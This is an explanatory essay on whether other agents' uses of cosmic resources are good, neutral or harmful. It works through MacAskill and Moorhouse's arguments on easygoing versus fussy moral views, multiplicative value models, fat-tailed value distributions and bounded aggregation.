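# Are Other Agents' Uses of Cosmic Resources Good, Neutral or Harmful?

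## What makes someone else's use of resources good, neutral or harmful?

Cosmic resources are the matter, energy, space and time that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use. If people or their successors settle other star systems, many agents with different aims will probably control parts of these resources, and some of them will care about the wrong things. Philosophers who write about the long-term future disagree about whether those agents' uses would do nearly as much good as the best possible use, a little good, no good, or harm.

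The supply of cosmic resources is finite. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated that a signal leaving Earth today at the speed of light could reach only galaxies that now lie within 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls this sphere the affectable universe. It contains less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe, and that fraction shrinks as space expands. These figures assume that the expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. The affectable universe still contains 20 billion galaxies, according to *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought.

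### A galaxy full of copies

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a case in which a million people each own one distant galaxy. Each owner can use it to run simulations of themselves ("self-sims") or to create something everybody values, such as civilisations of happy, flourishing people. Each values their own self-sims a thousand times as much as the shared good and cares negligibly about other people's self-sims. If the owners make no deals, they all fill their galaxies with self-sims. Each galaxy is then what its owner wanted but close to worthless to the other 999,999.

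What the galaxy is worth depends on the correct values, meaning the values by which one ought to judge outcomes, and not on the owner's enthusiasm or the neighbours' indifference. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that antirealists, who doubt that there are objective moral truths, can understand the correct values as the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. On that reading, two people may value the same galaxy differently without either being mistaken. The question also concerns only how good the outcome is, so someone could think the copies a terrible waste of a galaxy and still hold that the owner has every right to make them.

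If the copies enjoy their lives, each one adds happiness on the total view in population ethics, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and repetition doesn't reduce the total. If anything, the total view favours repetition. Forethought's *The Saturation View* lists as a problem for the total view that, with fixed resources, no population is better than one made up only of identical replicas of a few beings. A total utilitarian would object that the owner had replicated the wrong being, while someone who values variety would object to the replication itself.

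The copies might not enjoy their lives. Self-interested people could create low-value or even bad lives if doing so benefited them, and Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives digital servants as an example. Or the simulations might have no experiences at all, in which case anyone who thinks that only experience matters would consider the galaxy worthless. A galaxy of self-sims could therefore be a good, neutral or harmful use of resources.

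### The scale

MacAskill and Moorhouse value futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. Extinction means that humanity dies out and leaves no morally valuable successor. A best feasible future is one as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. A future is worth 0.3 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A future is worth -0.1 if extinction is exactly as good as a 1 in 11 chance of a best feasible future and a 10 in 11 chance of that future, because 1/11 × 1 + 10/11 × (-0.1) = 0. The scale assumes that we can compare any two prospects, which is false on some reasonable moral views.

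A single galaxy can be rated on a similar scale. Its value-efficiency is the value it produces per unit of resources, where the best possible use scores 1, and extinction and unused resources both score 0.

Assigning unused resources a value of zero is a choice of baseline, and people with some moral views will consider it biased. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that, on certain environmentalist views, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable cosmos as an eternal nature preserve. If an untouched galaxy is valuable in itself, an owner who settles it destroys some of that value and must make up for the loss before the settlement counts as better than doing nothing. People who see no value in an untouched galaxy would think that preserving it forgoes nearly everything it could have offered.

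How much one galaxy matters depends on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would then achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, assuming nobody else put the other galaxies to very good use. On a bounded view, total value cannot rise above some ceiling. If the ceiling is low enough, a civilisation could get close to it by using a small fraction of the available resources, or by using a large share of them inefficiently.

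Satiable preferences are ones that a small amount of resources satisfies almost fully. They concern what an agent wants, whereas the similar idea above concerns how to judge the result. In an example from Forethought, each person has $10,000 to spend. The benefit from basics such as food and shelter is the square root of the amount spent on them, so after x dollars the next dollar adds 1/(2√x). Self-sims add a steady 0.025 per dollar. The two rates are equal at x = 400, so each person spends $400 on basics and the other $9,600 on self-sims.

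Someone who owns a galaxy can satisfy all their satiable preferences with a tiny fraction of it. The rest goes to whichever of their preferences is insatiable, and that preference need not be altruistic. Forethought mentions people who would want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, people who might collect galaxies for their own sake, and people who might want ever more shrines to their own image.

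### Falling short and doing harm

We can judge a use of resources by how far it falls short of the best use and by whether it is better or worse than leaving the resources alone. It is easy to confuse the two and go from "almost worthless compared with what might have been" to "worthless" and then to "bad". A galaxy of mildly happy copies with a value-efficiency of 0.001 forgoes 99.9% of the value the galaxy could have yielded, but it is still better than an empty galaxy. A use with a value-efficiency of -0.001 falls short of the best by almost the same amount, but it is worse than leaving the galaxy empty.

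In their examples, Forethought's researchers assign a negative value to excessive punishment of wrongdoers, zero to large nature preserves, and a weakly positive value to personal consumption. These values differ mainly in sign, and someone deciding whether to push for the best use may see all three as roughly the same lost opportunity. The sign matters when the alternative is that nobody uses the resources.

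MacAskill and Moorhouse's common-sense utopia shows that a future can score low even when the lives in it are very good. They imagine a hundred billion people alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. War is gone, nature is restored, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. On a linear view this future scores barely above zero, because it is measured against the best possible future and leaves nearly all of the affectable universe unused. Moorhouse has since warned readers not to take such a score to mean that the future would be barren or hollow. Our own world, even without any harm or pain, might also achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. The joy and freedom in a near-zero utopia would be real, and could dwarf all the good that people have achieved so far. MacAskill writes that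 a future could be wonderful compared with the present and still fall radically short of what is possible.

A use of resources isn't necessarily even slightly good just because someone chooses it. MacAskill and Moorhouse remark in a footnote that the vast majority of possible uses seem to them to have essentially zero value, but that doesn't establish whether the uses owners choose are good, neutral or harmful. Possible uses include endless arrangements of matter that nobody would want. Owners choose from a much smaller set, and their choices could be better than the typical possible use, because they like happiness, at least their own, or worse, because some of them may like cruelty.

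### Easygoing and fussy views

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view easygoing if, on that view, a wide range of futures come close in value to the best feasible one, and fussy if only a narrow range do. They count a future as close if it is "mostly-great", meaning that it has more than half the value of the best feasible one.

They propose a test to make "wide" and "narrow" precise. It uses a reasonable probability distribution over how the future could go, given that humanity survives and that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the very best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. A view is fussy if mostly-great futures are very unlikely on that distribution, say below 1%. The more likely they are, the more easygoing the view. The test holds effort at today's level because a determined civilisation might hit even a tiny target, and the test is meant to measure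 only the target's size.

An extreme easygoing view appears in a footnote to *Convergence and Compromise*: if my friends, my family and I live good lives, and the future isn't abjectly bad, that is about as good as things can get. At the fussy end, accepting the view has an uncomfortable consequence. One should then hope for a 60% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, over a guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful. (Hoping for the gamble does not commit anyone to taking it, since there may be strong moral reasons against running such a risk on other people's behalf.)

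"Easygoing" also has a looser everyday sense, in which an easygoing person thinks that most of what others do with their resources is harmless. A view can be easygoing in either sense without being easygoing in the other, so knowing whether a view is fussy doesn't help much in working out whether, on that view, other people's galaxies are better than nothing. For example, a total utilitarian might think that nearly every galaxy people settle will be mildly good but that almost none will reach a thousandth of its potential. This view is relaxed about harm but very fussy. Someone else might think that mostly-great futures are likely, which makes their view easygoing by the test, but that most of the remaining futures are far worse than extinction.

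### Adding up the shares

Assume that value adds up linearly across resources. Let s be the share held by agents with correct values, who put all of it to the best use, and let q be the average value-efficiency of everyone else's uses, weighted by the resources each of them controls. Before any trade, the value of the future is

V = s + (1 - s)q

Here, V = 1 means that every resource goes to its best use. The results below assume that holders of correct values control 1% of cosmic resources.

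| Average value-efficiency of everyone else's uses (q) | Calculation | Value of the future (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 | 0.505 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 | 0.0199 |
| 0 | 0.01 + 0 | 0.01 |
| -0.1 | 0.01 - 0.99 × 0.1 | -0.089 |

When the holders of correct values control only 1% of resources, V is very nearly q, so the future is mostly great only if q exceeds about 0.495. V reaches zero when q = -s/(1 - s), which is about -0.0101 for a 1% share. If everyone else's uses are about a hundredth as bad, per unit of resources, as the best use is good, they cancel everything that the holders of correct values achieve.

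The formula also shows when ownership matters. Suppose the holders of correct values double their share from 1% to 2%. If q is 0.5, V rises only from 0.505 to 0.51, which hardly seems worth fighting over. If q is 0, V doubles. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect q to be low because they think the best uses achieve far more per unit of resources than almost any others. Trade between the owners could raise V above these figures, but threats could lower it.

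Because q is an average, a q of -0.1 could describe a universe of slightly unpleasant galaxies, or one in which nine-tenths of the other owners' resources produce nothing of value and a tenth go to uses as bad as the best are good. q can also fall below -1, since the worst uses may be more bad than the best are good. *Convergence and Compromise* includes a calculation in which 1% of all resources go to the worst possible uses because someone carries out threats. If bads and goods count equally, the future loses only 2 percentage points of its value. But if bads count a hundred times as much as goods, the future is worse than extinction even when the other 99% of resources go to their best use, because 0.99 - 0.01 × 100 = -0.01.

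The formula no longer applies on a bounded view, where the total good has a ceiling. If that ceiling is low, good use of just 1% of 20 billion galaxies, or 200 million, could bring the total close to it. How much the other 99% mattered would then depend mostly on whether their owners did harm and how that harm weighed against the good.

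## Why might the best uses be worth far more than ordinary ones?

In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give two arguments for their low estimate of the value of other owners' uses. One is that a good future requires getting many separate things right, and failing at one of them can spoil the rest. The other is that a few uses of resources probably produce far more value per unit than almost all the others.

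### Flaws that nobody notices

Most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and often not even the victims could see that these practices were wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that people today are in a similar position. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People who don't care about animals can usually find another catastrophe by their own values, such as millions of child deaths from easily preventable diseases, or 70 million abortions a year. Common-sense utopia could also have a serious flaw, even if everyone in it is content.

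The society's small size may be one failing. Its inhabitants might never see it as one, because a larger society wouldn't make them any better off.

They could also get population ethics wrong. On the total view, a fixed stock of resources might do the most good by supporting vast numbers of beings at a lower level of welfare, so a small, extremely happy population would achieve almost none of the possible value. Critical-level views count only the wellbeing above some positive threshold and subtract any shortfall below it, so they can favour the smaller, happier population instead. If a civilisation ran digital beings for a single task and then shut them down, that future might have negative value on a critical-level view even if the beings were happy, because their lives would be so short.

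People might own digital beings and treat them like any other software. Even if these beings didn't suffer, the loss could be enormous, because their lives could be much worse than they might have been. Owning them could be wrong even if they enjoy their work. But if they receive full voting rights and multiply faster than humans, they will soon control most of society. On the view that human values are special, almost everything worthwhile might then be lost.

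Which future is best could also depend on which theory of wellbeing is correct. Hedonists hold that only conscious experience makes a life go well, objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and preference theorists care about whether people get what they want. These theories have similar practical implications today, because money, health and education improve lives according to all three. But a society that can design minds could fill its galaxies with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. An objective-list theorist might say that this future had lost nearly everything of value. If hedonists are right, it would be wasteful to support lives of striving and friendship when the same resources could run happiness machines.

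Every way of dividing up space also has risks. If galaxies go to whoever arrives first, a few grabby owners could end up with nearly all of them. If everyone receives an equal share and can't trade it easily, many galaxies may go to people who squander or misuse them. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a liberal society might lock in its values before thinking them through, or ban the most valuable goods, much as countries now ban most recreational drugs.

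However, the list mixes disagreements between moral theories with requirements that a single theory imposes. A hedonist wouldn't mark down happiness machines for lacking autonomy, because hedonists don't value autonomy for its own sake. Probably only some of these issues matter under the correct values, so a good future may not have to get all of them right, even if there are a dozen ways to be wrong about ethics.

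### Multiplying the factors

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest scoring a future between 0 and 1 on each of several factors and multiplying the scores to get its value. A future with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 averages 0.78, but the product is only 0.021 because of the single bad score.

One toy model treats a future's value as the product of five factors, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth (1/2)^5, or about 3% of the maximum, and even a future better than three-quarters of the alternatives is worth only about 3.4%.

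They put the value of the best feasible future in this model at about 0.48, which is the 99.9th percentile. But they define a best feasible future by the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64. With that benchmark, a mostly-great future needs a raw score of 0.32, and about 0.6% of futures reach it. With the lower benchmark, 1.6% would qualify. Only the corrected share is below 1%, their threshold for a fussy view, so the correction helps their case.

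The benchmark could be even higher, because the test for fussiness assumes today's level of effort, while the definition of a best feasible future also includes futures in which people try very hard. If deliberate effort brings more than one future in 10,000 close to a perfect score, the benchmark rises to nearly 1, and fewer than 0.1% of the toy model's futures count as mostly great.

These results depend heavily on the factors being independent. Some factors are probably correlated, since a society that reasons carefully about digital minds will probably also reason carefully about population ethics, and a dictator who ignores one may well ignore the other. Other factors can conflict, since with fixed resources, more people can mean less for each. The table compares the original model with one in which all five scores are always equal, and with one in which the scores are independent but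 we average them instead of multiplying.

| Five scores, each uniform between 0 and 1 | Average future | Best feasible future (99.99th percentile) | Share of futures worth at least half the best feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Always equal, multiplied | 0.17 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Independent, averaged | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |

Perfect correlation between the factors is as unrealistic as perfect independence, but it makes the average future more than five times as valuable as independence does, without improving the average score on any factor.

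The uniform distribution is another strong assumption, because it gives the typical future a score of about 0.5 on everything. If material abundance and better knowledge raised the scores so that each was uniform between 0.8 and 1, the average product would be 0.59.

The result also depends on the number of factors, and nobody has offered a way to count them. Population ethics could count as one factor or as three (how many lives there are, how long they last and how well they go). Each extra uniformly distributed factor halves the average value of the future, so dividing the same considerations more finely makes the future look worse. In a comment on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that if value is the product of numerous factors, people will still get many of them wrong after any intervention, and the future will remain an extreme failure. MacAskill replied, in the discussion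 under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, that this is true of 100 factors but perhaps not of five.

When factors are multiplied, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another, but only up to a point. Doubling one score cancels out halving another, but a future that scores near zero on any factor has almost no value, however high its other scores. Multiplication is clearly right for some factors. Total wellbeing, for example, is the number of lives multiplied by the average wellbeing per life, so if either is tiny, the total is too. Multiplication seems much less natural for goods like pleasure and knowledge. A galaxy of blissful beings who know nothing still contains their pleasure, and an objective-list theorist could add the value of the two goods instead.

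MacAskill and Moorhouse appeal to the example of someone whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression. They think this person's wellbeing might be closer to that of the median life than to that of the best lives. That is plausible, but the median life is still well above worthless, whereas if wellbeing were a product of factors and one was near zero, this person's life would be nearly worthless.

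### Futures worse than nothing

Because this model multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, the result is never negative, and the worst a surviving civilisation can do is be worth almost as little as extinction. One critic of the essay thought this was a major mistake, because humanity could easily produce a future worse than nothing, for example by spreading suffering wild animals across the universe or by giving digital beings no moral consideration. The list of flaws supports the critic, since it includes mistreated digital minds and civilisations that tolerate too much suffering.

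It would be better to let only one factor go negative. If they all could, two negative scores would multiply to a positive one, and a future that was terrible in two ways would count as good. Suppose the one factor measures how good or bad the average life is, and the other four, such as the number of lives, scale the result. If its score is uniformly distributed between -0.2 and 1, one future in six is worse than extinction, although the average value of a future only falls from 0.031 to 0.025. If the range is -1 to 1, half of all futures are worse than extinction and the average is zero. In both cases, growth makes a bad civilisation worse, whereas in the original model a higher score on any factor is always an improvement.

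In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader complained that the series assumes a future that is good on balance. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to focus the argument on improving good ones, and that they don't think negative futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring. That is a fair reason to leave them out of an essay about missed potential, but the toy model can't help us decide whether other people's galaxies are better than empty ones, because it assumes that they are.

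### A few uses far ahead of the rest

The fat-tail argument is easiest to follow on a linear view. If value adds up across regions, we can divide the future into parcels of resources and score each parcel separately. Some arrangement of matter then yields the most value per unit, and the best possible future repeats that arrangement as often as it can. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that it might be as large as a planet and last for an epoch, or it might be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. (People who think that near-copies add less and less value would get off here, since for them the worth of one parcel depends on what the others contain.)

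A distribution has a fat tail if extreme values turn up much more often than they would on a bell curve. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers are standard examples. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that value per unit of resources is probably another, and that only a small fraction of resources will go to uses at least half as valuable as the best one. One of their reasons is that an arrangement's value may be the product of its performance on many dimensions, which would produce a fat tail. This part of their case therefore depends on the argument that value is such a product.

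Even if hardly any uses reach half the best score, ordinary uses might still be worth a lot. Suppose people with correct values control 1% of resources and their uses score 1, while everyone else's uses score between 0.1 and 0.4, with an average of 0.25. The future is then not mostly great, but it is worth about 0.26, and nearly all of that comes from people with the wrong values. If everyone else's uses averaged 0.001, the future would be worth only about 0.011.

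Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers a claim, "Extremity of the Best", that would put ordinary uses near the bottom of that range. The claim is roughly that the most efficient uses of resources produce more than a thousand times as much value per unit as the average of the other uses that have positive value. The paper is agnostic about whether this is true.

They reject the argument that likely uses must be worthless because almost all possible ones are. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, but General Motors still makes working cars. They also point out that uses can have negative value, which rules out the standard forms of the best-known fat-tailed distributions, because those allow only positive values. Physics probably limits the value that a unit of resources can yield. Some future people will deliberately aim for the highest possible value,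 and a much smaller number may aim for the lowest, so the distribution should have a bump at each end. Calling it "heavy-tailed" therefore doesn't settle how much better the best uses are, which depends on how thick the tail is and where it stops.

MacAskill and Moorhouse anticipate such doubts. They argue that if we are merely uncertain whether the distribution has a fat tail, our expected distribution has one. Suppose an ordinary use is worth 1 unit, and we are 90% confident that the best use is also worth 1 and 10% confident that it is worth 1,000. The best use is then worth 100.9 units in expectation, and the ordinary use is worth about 1% of that. But this result depends on holding the value of the ordinary use constant. If we instead fix the value of the best use at 1 on both hypotheses, the ordinary use is worth 1 on the first and 0.001 on the second, so in expectation it is worth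 about 90% of the best use.

It makes sense to hold the value of ordinary pleasure constant when we are uncertain how much bliss a computer can produce, but there is no agreed way to choose what to hold constant when we are uncertain which moral theory is true. *Beyond Existential Risk* warns of a further problem with fixing the value of ordinary uses in the moral case. Someone who gives weight to a theory on which the best use is a thousand times better should also give some weight to theories on which it is a hundred thousand or ten billion times better. Unless their credence falls quickly enough as these multiples grow, the expected value of the best use has no limit.

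### Reports of extreme experiences

The most direct evidence for fat tails comes from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect both men exaggerated, but take their reports as a sign of how intense such experiences can be.

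They also cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023). *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* proposes that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and happen often enough to matter for policy. In 2019 the researchers recruited people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them $1.75 each. Respondents described their most intense pleasures and pains, rated them on a slider from 0 to 10, and then stated how many times more intense the top experience was than the second most intense. The researchers removed 13 of the 110 responses because they seemed to come from bots or people who weren't taking part seriously.

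The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. In the larger of the two samples, with 95 usable answers on pleasure and 91 on pain, the middle half of answers ran from 1.1 to 3 for pleasure and 1.2 to 5 for pain. That sample leaves out six answers of 100 or more. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reason that if one step near the top of the range doubles the intensity, about six more such steps would stretch the range to roughly a hundredfold. They also simulated people who recall 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. The pattern of reported ratios looked more like the simulations that drew experiences from a lognormal distribution, which has a heavy tail, than those that drew from a normal one. They rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the simulation tests the shape of the pattern, not the size of the ratios.

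On the sliders, the median score for pleasure was 9.6 for the most intense experience and 8.5 for the second, a ratio of only about 1.1. More than 85% of respondents stated a larger ratio in words than their own scores implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people run out of room at the top of a ten-point scale and so score their most extreme experiences too close together. That could be right, but some respondents may also have said "twice as intense" just to mean "much more intense", and the researchers acknowledge that some may have exaggerated. Some also struggled with the numbers, and even after earlier exclusions, about one in six gave the second most intense experience the higher score. This was a small pilot that relied on memory, and the researchers describe its support for their view as tentative.

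Other evidence about human experience points the other way. In many senses, perceived intensity grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each equal step in sensation takes a larger increase in light or sound than the last. *Beyond Existential Risk* cites some indication that pleasant feelings work similarly, but notes that this could hold within each kind of pleasure while some kinds are vastly better than others. For example, holding a second newborn might add less than holding the first, but either could still be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

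They also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives, and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of neutral existence. Most of us would probably take the ten years, or at least hesitate. That suggests we don't think the best possible experience is more than about a thousand times better than the best we have had, though we may lack the imagination to judge.

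None of this is strong evidence about how good the experiences of future minds could be, because evolution didn't design humans for wellbeing. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can't gain as much in the same time, which may be why terrible pain is so much easier to cause than rapturous joy. Minds designed for joy might have experiences far better than any that humans report. The survey can't show how much better, and it didn't measure the resources an experience requires. On other theories of wellbeing, it's even less clear what would count as evidence. For example, it's hard to know how to find out whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

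How often people experience something also differs from how often they would choose to. Ecstasy is rare for us because our brains and circumstances seldom produce it. Someone who owned a galaxy and wanted ecstasy could give it to every mind there, all the time. A fat tail in human memories is therefore compatible with a future in which peak experiences are common, and with one in which hardly any owner chooses to create them.

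## Which moral theories rate most futures as nearly ideal?

Hidden flaws and fat tails are reasons to think that most uses of resources fall far short of the best. How much this matters depends on one's moral view, so MacAskill and Moorhouse sort moral views by how the greatest achievable value grows with the resources a civilisation controls. They conclude that nearly every plausible view is fussy, meaning that it rates few futures as nearly ideal, and that the one clearly easygoing kind has serious problems.

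### Views without a ceiling

On an unbounded view, enough resources could produce any amount of value. MacAskill and Moorhouse quickly set aside two versions. If value grew faster than resources, it would be worth accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. If value grew ever more slowly but without limit, the view would have most of the problems of bounded views as well as those of linear ones. That leaves linear views, which they judge to be fussy.

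On a linear view, using the Milky Way perfectly yields only one part in 20 billion of the possible value, so a mostly-great future has to use a large part of the affectable universe and use it well. The share of resources used, multiplied by their average value-efficiency, must roughly exceed one half. A civilisation that used 80% of the galaxies would need an average value-efficiency above 0.625.

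People could meet linear views' demand for scale without caring about value, because anyone who wants more galaxies has a reason to acquire them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that widespread settlement of other star systems is likely if humanity survives. Their verdict on linear views therefore rests mainly on the claim that ordinary uses of resources produce much less value than the best uses. A linear view would be easygoing if the average galaxy produced 70% as much value as it would if put to its best use.

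They also consider why even a classical utilitarian might find that extra galaxies matter less and less. The utilitarian might mainly want to raise the chance of creating infinite value, or to bargain with distant civilisations or with beings who may be simulating us. Someone with these aims would try the most promising approaches first, so later resources would achieve less. But the future would go well only if a civilisation pursued one of these very unusual aims, so the view would still be fussy.

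### A ceiling on the value of the universe

On a bounded view, extra goods add less and less value as total value approaches its ceiling. A simple example is v(x) = x/(x + 1), where x is the amount of good in the universe and the ceiling is 1. The first unit of good raises total value to 0.5, and the next nine raise it only to 0.91.

Suppose humanity could add at most 100 units. In an otherwise empty universe, a civilisation that added only 10 would reach 0.909 out of a possible 0.990, or 92% of the achievable value, so the view looks easygoing in this case. If the universe already held a million units, adding 10 would achieve only 10% of the improvement that adding 100 would, because any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, such as from 1,000,000 to 1,000,100. Each unit would add very little to the total, but that doesn't affect the result, because the scale compares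 each future with the best one humanity could achieve.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the universe probably does hold that much value. According to leading cosmological theories, the observable part is tiny compared with the whole, which may be infinite, so a vast number of alien civilisations probably exist beyond our reach. A view that caps the value of the whole universe would then be linear in practice, and fussy for the same reason as linear views.

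Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, proved related results for views on which the value of a population isn't a simple sum. As the "background population" of beings unaffected by our choices grows, many of these views come to agree with some additive view. In one of their examples, ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. If only average welfare matters, the first option is better however many people we could create. But if there are also 10^15 background beings with an average welfare of zero, creating a trillion new people raises the overall average about 150 times as much as doubling the welfare of the original ten billion.

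How large the background must be depends on the populations we compare. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations, which include past animals, are at least substantially larger than the present human population. A civilisation with 20 billion galaxies could be far larger than those background populations, so we also need the premise about distant aliens to treat its value as linear. If the universe already contains infinite good, the curve may be completely flat. Nothing humanity did would then matter on this view, and asking whether the view was easygoing or fussy would make no sense.

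### A ceiling on humanity's own contribution

To get an easygoing view, one could apply the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. The ceiling must also be low, because if it were far above anything the affectable universe could yield, humanity would again be on a nearly straight part of the curve.

The verdict then depends on how the view combines good things, such as flourishing lives, with bad things, such as lives of suffering. Let g be the amount of good and b the amount of bad, measured so that one unit of good offsets one unit of bad on a linear view. Separate aggregation applies the curve v to each total and adds the results, giving v(g) + v(-b). Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the curve, giving v(g - b).

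MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a future with 10 goods and 1 bad to a future with 5 goods and no bads. They don't specify the curve. The table uses v(x) = x/(1 + |x|), which matches the earlier curve for goods and mirrors it for bads.

| Method | 10 goods, 1 bad | 5 goods, no bads |
|---|---|---|
| Separate: v(g) + v(-b) | 0.909 - 0.500 = 0.409 | 0.833 |
| Joint: v(g - b) | v(9) = 0.900 | 0.833 |

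With separate aggregation, the single bad subtracts more than half of the value the ten goods add, because the first bad falls on the steepest part of its curve while the last few goods fall on a nearly flat part of theirs. With joint aggregation, the bad cancels only one of the ten goods, and the larger future is better.

### One bad star system in 10^22

Suppose that a common-sense utopia around a single star is worth half of the maximum, so v(1) = 0.5. The affectable universe contains about 10^22 stars. Suppose also that a civilisation settles them all and makes every system as good as common-sense utopia except one, which is as bad as each of the others is good. The goods are then worth almost exactly 1, and the bads are worth v(-1) = -0.5. With separate aggregation, the future is therefore worth just under half of what was achievable and narrowly fails to be mostly great.

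The bads needn't all be in one place. One part in 10^22 of every system would have the same effect. The same fraction of the world's wealth, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent. (They give a figure below one ten-millionth of a cent, apparently because they confused cents with dollars.)

If badness has no lower limit, even fewer futures count as nearly ideal on this view. MacAskill and Moorhouse find unlimited badness more plausible than limited badness, because it seems possible to make any dystopia twice as bad by making it much larger. If every bad star system subtracted 0.5, two of them would cancel all the good in the other 10^22 star systems.

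However, this result applies to civilisations that spread. Suppose every common-sense utopia contains suffering equal to a millionth of its good. One star system with such a utopia is worth almost exactly 0.5. A thousand are worth 0.998, a million about 0.5 again, and 10^22 practically nothing, because by then both the goods and the bads have reached their limits. On this view, a society that settled a thousand stars and stopped would have a nearly ideal future, but it would lose almost all of that value if it went on to fill the universe with equally pleasant worlds. Whether the view is fussy therefore depends partly on how likely people are to keep expanding. The view also implies that once humanity has a few thousand good star systems, other owners can add almost nothing by using their galaxies well but can do enormous damage by using them slightly badly.

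It is also unclear what to count as one bad. In the discussion under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a reader called OscarD wondered whether the units should be moments, whole lives or galaxies. A happy life that includes some toothache contains no bads if we count lives, but several if we count moments. If we count moments, bads will make up far more than one part in 10^22 of almost any large civilisation.

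### The easygoing exception

With joint aggregation, one bad star system is a trivial loss. Even if 40% of the 10^22 systems were as bad as the rest were good, good systems would outnumber bad ones by 2 × 10^21, and the future would be almost ideal. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this kind of view is probably easygoing.

That verdict assumes that goods will usually outweigh bads. On a joint view with a low ceiling, how good the future is depends almost entirely on whether the total value is positive or negative. If holders of correct values use 1% of resources perfectly and everyone else's uses have an average value-efficiency of 0.0001, the future is nearly ideal. If that average is -0.02, the total is negative and the future is a disaster. On such a view, wasted resources matter very little, but the future is nearly ideal only if the galaxies other people use are, on average, not much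 worse than empty ones.

MacAskill and Moorhouse object that such a view moves too abruptly between these verdicts, a problem they call scale-tipping. Suppose a future contains a million galaxies of bads and just enough galaxies of goods to balance them. The total is zero, so this future is no better than extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star raises the total to 1 and makes the future mostly great, although the million galaxies of bads are still there. It seems absurd that one pleasant solar system could make so much difference.

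In the same discussion, OscarD proposed avoiding this by multiplying average welfare by a number that grows ever more slowly with the size of the population. One more happy star system would then hardly change either factor. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had originally proposed the simplest view of this type, and agreed that it avoids scale-tipping. But it may not be easygoing, because a mostly-great future would need an average welfare of about half the best achievable average, however large the population. If some minds can be a thousand times happier than ordinary ones, a universe of ordinarily happy people would score close to zero.

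A second objection to any view that caps humanity's contribution is that it can recommend a stochastically dominated option, which seems irrational to choose. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Suppose that the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability, and that we must choose between two policies.

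- Policy A adds 10 units in either case, so the universe ends up with 10 or 20.
- Policy B adds 21 units if the rest of the universe is empty and 1 unit if it isn't, so the universe ends up with 21 or 11.

Policy B dominates policy A, since an even chance of 11 or 21 is better than an even chance of 10 or 20. But under a view that applies the curve x/(x + 1) to our contribution, A scores 0.91 and B averages only 0.73. A scores higher because it makes our own contribution more reliable, even though B is better for the universe as a whole.

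Finally, a view with a low ceiling on goods and no comparable limit on bads may favour extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an illustrative figure of -10,000 for the worst feasible future on such a view, where the best is worth 1. A risk of one in 10,000 of the worst future would then be enough to cancel a near-certainty of the best. (Extinction might not look so attractive if aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe and were even more likely to produce something terrible.)

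A lower limit on badness removes this problem but creates another. If a world is already close to the limit, more suffering hardly makes it worse. A joint view could then recommend a 50–50 gamble that either adds an arbitrarily large amount of suffering or adds enough good to compensate for the suffering that already exists.

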